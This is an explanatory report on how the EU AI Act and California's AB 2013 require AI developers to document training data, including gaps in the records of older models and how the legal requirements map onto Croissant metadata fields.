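BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels, has just under a billion words. It would count as large only if the public text used to train a model came to less than about 33 billion words, so a provider training on trillions of words could use all of it without naming it. For a large dataset, the provider only has to give a name and a link. If there is no working link, the provider describes the dataset in general terms and gives approximate collection dates, or writes "not known". The template doesn't require providers to report how much annotators earned or whether the people in a dataset consented.

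### Gaps in the records of older models

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. Under the notice, they may omit information if, despite their best efforts, it isn't available or retrieving it would be a "disproportionate burden", but they should state and justify the gap.

This is a sensible way to treat missing records, because readers learn that someone looked for them. But the notice doesn't define a disproportionate burden, and with so few published figures on the cost of retrofitting, the regulator will find it hard to judge whether an excuse is valid.

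The concession also depends on the age of the model, not the age of the data. A company that trained a new model in 2026 on a dataset from 2015 can't use the concession, although the records may be just as hard to find. It has to rely on smaller allowances, such as writing "not known" for the dates of a public dataset.

According to the notice, the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, will start enforcement on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

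For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026, before enforcement started. They found four, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that didn't carry the official title. In it, Microsoft answered the question of whether it used public data to train the model by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

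The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points. Overall transparency scores ranged from 33% for Phi-4 to 93% for Apertus, a family of Swiss open models. Readers don't always learn much from a high-scoring document. Bria got 87%, but its developer trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. SmolLM3 got 83% although its summary gives no details of the earlier model it was built from. Blankvoort and colleagues supposed that the earlier model predated the rule.

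### High-risk systems

The Act's more demanding data rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to have data governance practices that cover the data's origin, how it was collected, why any personal data was originally collected, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people and identify relevant gaps. Article 11 requires them to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists its contents, including the provenance and main characteristics of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the labelling procedures.

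These duties match the RAI fields much more closely than the public summary does, and they are harder to meet for old data. A company that trains hiring software on CVs from 2012 would have to establish why they were originally collected. Unlike the notice, Article 10 makes no allowance for records that no longer exist. Under Article 10, data should be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", but that qualifier applies to the data itself, not its documentation.

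Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, or by August 2030 if public authorities are meant to use it. A private company could therefore keep using an old system with undocumented training data for years.

None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, nobody can observe how providers deal with missing records under these rules.

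### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code required developers to post documentation of their training data on their own websites by 1 January 2026, and requires them to do so again before each new release or substantial modification. It applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. The law sets no cut-off date for the data, so it covers a 2023 system trained on photographs taken in 2009. It is less clear whether a developer must document a system that it released in 2022 and withdrew before the deadline.

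The law lists 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data was collected and whether it includes personal information. Developers can give the number of data points as a range and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing. The law has no provision for missing records. A developer who can't find out when a dataset was collected can presumably say so but, unlike an EU provider, has no official assurance that this is acceptable.

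Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, trace how the bill became vaguer in the legislature. Opponents complained about trade secrets and technical feasibility, and lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary".

Developers have taken the phrase literally. OpenAI posted a short document that groups its data into broad categories, such as public data, data from partners and data from users. In one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, Google said that datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training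 data?* that an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular drawing can at best learn a source and a range of dates to investigate.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order. This wasn't a complete defeat. In passages reprinted by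 The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, but not yet a likelihood.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so its ruling will not settle the constitutional questions. Developers must still comply in the meantime, and xAI has posted its own disclosure.

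### The legal requirements beside Croissant's fields

Croissant has a place for most of what these laws ask about, though the match is often loose:

| Information | EU public summary | AB 2013 | EU high-risk rules | Croissant field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and source | Name and link for large public datasets | Sources or owners | Origin of the data | name, url, creator, rai:dataCollectionRawData |
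| Rights | Whether the provider has commercial licences | Whether bought or licensed; any copyright, trademark or patent protection | Not listed | license |
| Size | One of three ranges for each kind of data | Number of data points, as a range if preferred | Assessment of whether there is enough suitable data | No core or RAI field |
| Collection dates | Yes, or "not known" for public datasets | Yes | Not listed separately | rai:dataCollectionTimeframe |
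| Collection method | Behaviour of web crawlers | Not listed | Yes | rai:dataCollection, rai:dataCollectionType |
| Personal information | Whether the provider used its users' data | Yes or no | Original purpose of collection | rai:personalSensitiveInformation (partial match) |
| Labelling | Short description if the provider hired people | Types of label | Labelling procedures | rai:dataAnnotationProtocol |
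| Cleaning | Removal of illegal content | Whether and why | Cleaning methods | rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated it | Whether used | Not listed | rai:hasSyntheticData (NeurIPS's addition) |
| Biases | Not required | Not required | Yes | rai:dataBiases |
| Annotator demographics | Not required | Not required | Not listed | rai:annotatorDemographics |
| Date of first use in development | Not required | Yes | Not listed | None |

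The last row can't go in a dataset's description at all, because the answer is different for every developer who uses the dataset.

None of these laws names Croissant or any other metadata format. Annex IV mentions datasheets, which are prose documents, but doesn't specify which questions they should answer. California requires only "documentation" on a website. The European Commission offers its template as a PDF and a Word document, and providers have published their completed templates as web pages and PDFs. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the narrative answers in these templates varied so much in form that they were hard to assess consistently.

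### Whether law will drive adoption

A legal duty gives companies a reason they otherwise lack to document their data, and MLCommons designed some of the RAI fields with compliance in mind. Structured metadata could also save companies work. As the table shows, a company that sells in both Europe and California has to answer overlapping questions in up to three documents. It could keep one machine-readable record for each dataset and generate the documents from it.

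So far, though, companies have met the public requirements with prose, and the California lawsuit may keep the required level of detail low. The state defends AB 2013 partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that xAI's trade-secret claim would be much weaker if the state accepted disclosures as general as OpenAI's. Accepting them would help California in court but remove most of the pressure to record anything in detail. The high-risk rules will require more, but that documentation is for regulators and doesn't have to be public, so it won't fill in missing metadata on Hugging Face.

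The laws also put the duty on people who may not have the answers. A model developer can say which datasets it used, but only the creators might know how they chose the annotators or what a consent form said. Shen and colleagues reply that developers probably know or control parts of the supply chain when they work with data producers. This is convincing for new data that a company orders, because the contract can require a Croissant file with the RAI fields filled in. It is much less convincing for a free dataset that a graduate student put online in 2015, because the student has no contract with the developer and no duty under either law to answer the developer's questions. On this point, the AI Act has only a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, which says that developers of free and open-source AI components should be encouraged to use documentation such as model cards and datasheets.

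The Commission could do more to encourage adoption without new legislation. It plans to offer its template as an online form. If the form saved each answer in a named field, it could also export Croissant metadata for the public datasets on the list. The notice includes no plan for such an export. Even with one, most RAI fields would stay empty because the template requires so little information about public datasets.

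Stricter law could also lead companies to replace older datasets that are poorly documented, since this may be cheaper than investigating where the data came from in order to explain it to a regulator. That might be good for the people their systems affect, but the old datasets would still be poorly documented for everyone else who uses them.
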